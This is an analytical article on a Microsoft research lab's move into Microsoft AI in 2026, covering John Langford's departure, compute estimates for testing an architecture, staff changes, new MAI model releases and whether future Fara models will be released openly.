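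The division took ideas from elsewhere, including an attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3 and NVIDIA's way of compressing data between experts. It also made its own findings, such as that reinforcement learning gave better results if the learning rate had been lowered during pretraining to a tenth of its peak, instead of the more common hundredth. This is research by any ordinary definition, and publishing it in such detail helps other developers. But the division was mostly improving a known design step by step, and in its report it favors "simple, scalable recipes". Langford wanted to give models new fundamental capabilities, which is a different kind of work. "Aggressively not research" is therefore wrong about the division's work, though it could fairly describe how little interest the division took in projects like his.

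The ladder would have been a good way to settle whether the Full Bandwidth Transformer is worth using. Wang and colleagues, who designed it, concluded that their models match or approach standard ones trained on about 50 percent more tokens. Their less demanding training schedule takes 1.28 times as much compute per token as standard training, so if the loss followed the same pattern, the efficiency gain would be about 1.5 / 1.28 ≈ 1.17. The same calculation for the outside test by Xiong and colleagues gives 1.18 / 1.25 ≈ 0.94, which would be a reason to reject the design.

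Such a test would have been cheap for Microsoft AI. The four smallest models on its ladder use 0.365, 0.76, 1.5 and 2.6 billion parameters per token, and it normally tests new architectures with at least 100 tokens per parameter. Measured as parameters times tokens, in billions of each, all four runs together cost

100 × (0.365² + 0.76² + 1.5² + 2.6²) ≈ 970

while pretraining MAI-Base-1 cost 34.7 × 30,000 ≈ 1,040,000. The test would therefore take about a thousandth of the computation of the main run, even with the extra passes for feedback. The larger expense would be the engineers' time, since someone would have to add feedback to the division's software. Microsoft AI may have had better uses for those people, or may have run a test that nobody has mentioned publicly. But if Langford is right that it wouldn't seriously consider his ideas, the cost of computing power is a poor excuse.

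Suleyman has since told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed OpenAI's comparable model with a quarter of the computing power, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*. According to 凤凰网, he was comparing it with the model behind GPT-5.6, in private tests of how well each predicts information. Scaling alone can't produce that saving, so the division must have had better methods, better data or both. Some of the saving probably reflects industry-wide progress in methods, because OpenAI trained its model earlier.

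### Who left and who stayed

Langford's is the only departure after the move that has a clear public account. He doesn't say where he went or where he found places for his team. Five other researchers, including Dylan Foster and Paul Mineiro, were already on the lab's alumni list in July 2026, so the reorganization can't have caused them to leave.

The public record doesn't confirm Langford's remark that every other founding leader "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", though he may well know more about his former colleagues' plans than they have made public. Of the people known to have led the lab at or near its start, Sébastien Bubeck was missing from the July staff list, so he had probably left before September. If Langford counted him, the similar conclusion can't have been a reaction to the move. Ahmed Awadallah was still on the list, and so was Rafah Hosn, who may have been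 part of the founding leadership. Neither seems to have said publicly what they did next. EconoTimes found Kamar listed as director in November, but the page was last updated on 14 September, so it is good evidence only that she held the post when the lab moved.

Later departures will be harder to interpret because on 26 October Microsoft (2026) announced a voluntary exit offer, which gave employees a reason to leave that had nothing to do with the lab.

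The founders' choices affect some projects less than others. Nearly everyone who wrote the Fara-1.5 paper was still at the lab in July, and a group that large could continue without one or two of its leaders. The New York research depended on fewer people and has lost the most senior of them.

Langford also wrote that there would be no internships "with the folks there" in the coming year. He could have meant the whole lab or only the people he had worked with, and Microsoft has not commented. If the whole lab stops taking interns, it will lose some of the people who run its experiments and a way to find new researchers.

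### Output since September

A paper published this autumn would be weak evidence that the lab's research continues, because most of the work behind it would date from before the move. Langford's October keynote, for example, took place after the lab had joined Microsoft AI, but he presented a codebase the lab had built at Microsoft Research. A paper on experiments begun after September would be much better evidence, but three months is a short time to produce one.

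Microsoft AI has continued to release models at a fast pace. In November it announced seven more, including MAI Code 2 for the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, MAI Cyber 2 Flash and MAI Image 2.7, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). These extend the division's existing product lines. Some of the lab's former members may have worked on them, but there is no public evidence that they did.

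The division's plans suit the lab's small models better than its practice of releasing them openly. Farhadi, the head of the Superintelligence team, told GeekWire in August that for much business work he preferred a narrower model that did the job as well or better at a fraction of the cost. He expected companies to compete more on cost, reliability and specialization than on size, which fits Fara well. He called himself a strong advocate of open source and did not rule out an open release, but GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term. Microsoft offers MAI-Thinking-1 through Foundry and has not released its frontier models for download. If it offers the lab's next models only through Foundry, the lab's research could continue, but outside developers could lose much of what made it useful to them.

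The next Fara model should be an early test of whether the group's work continues. The lab released Fara-7B in November 2025 and Fara-1.5 seven months later, so at the same pace a successor would come out around January 2027. Its author list and license would show whether the team had stayed together after the move and was still committed to open release. Its starting model and teacher would show whether the team had kept its own methods or adopted Microsoft AI's.
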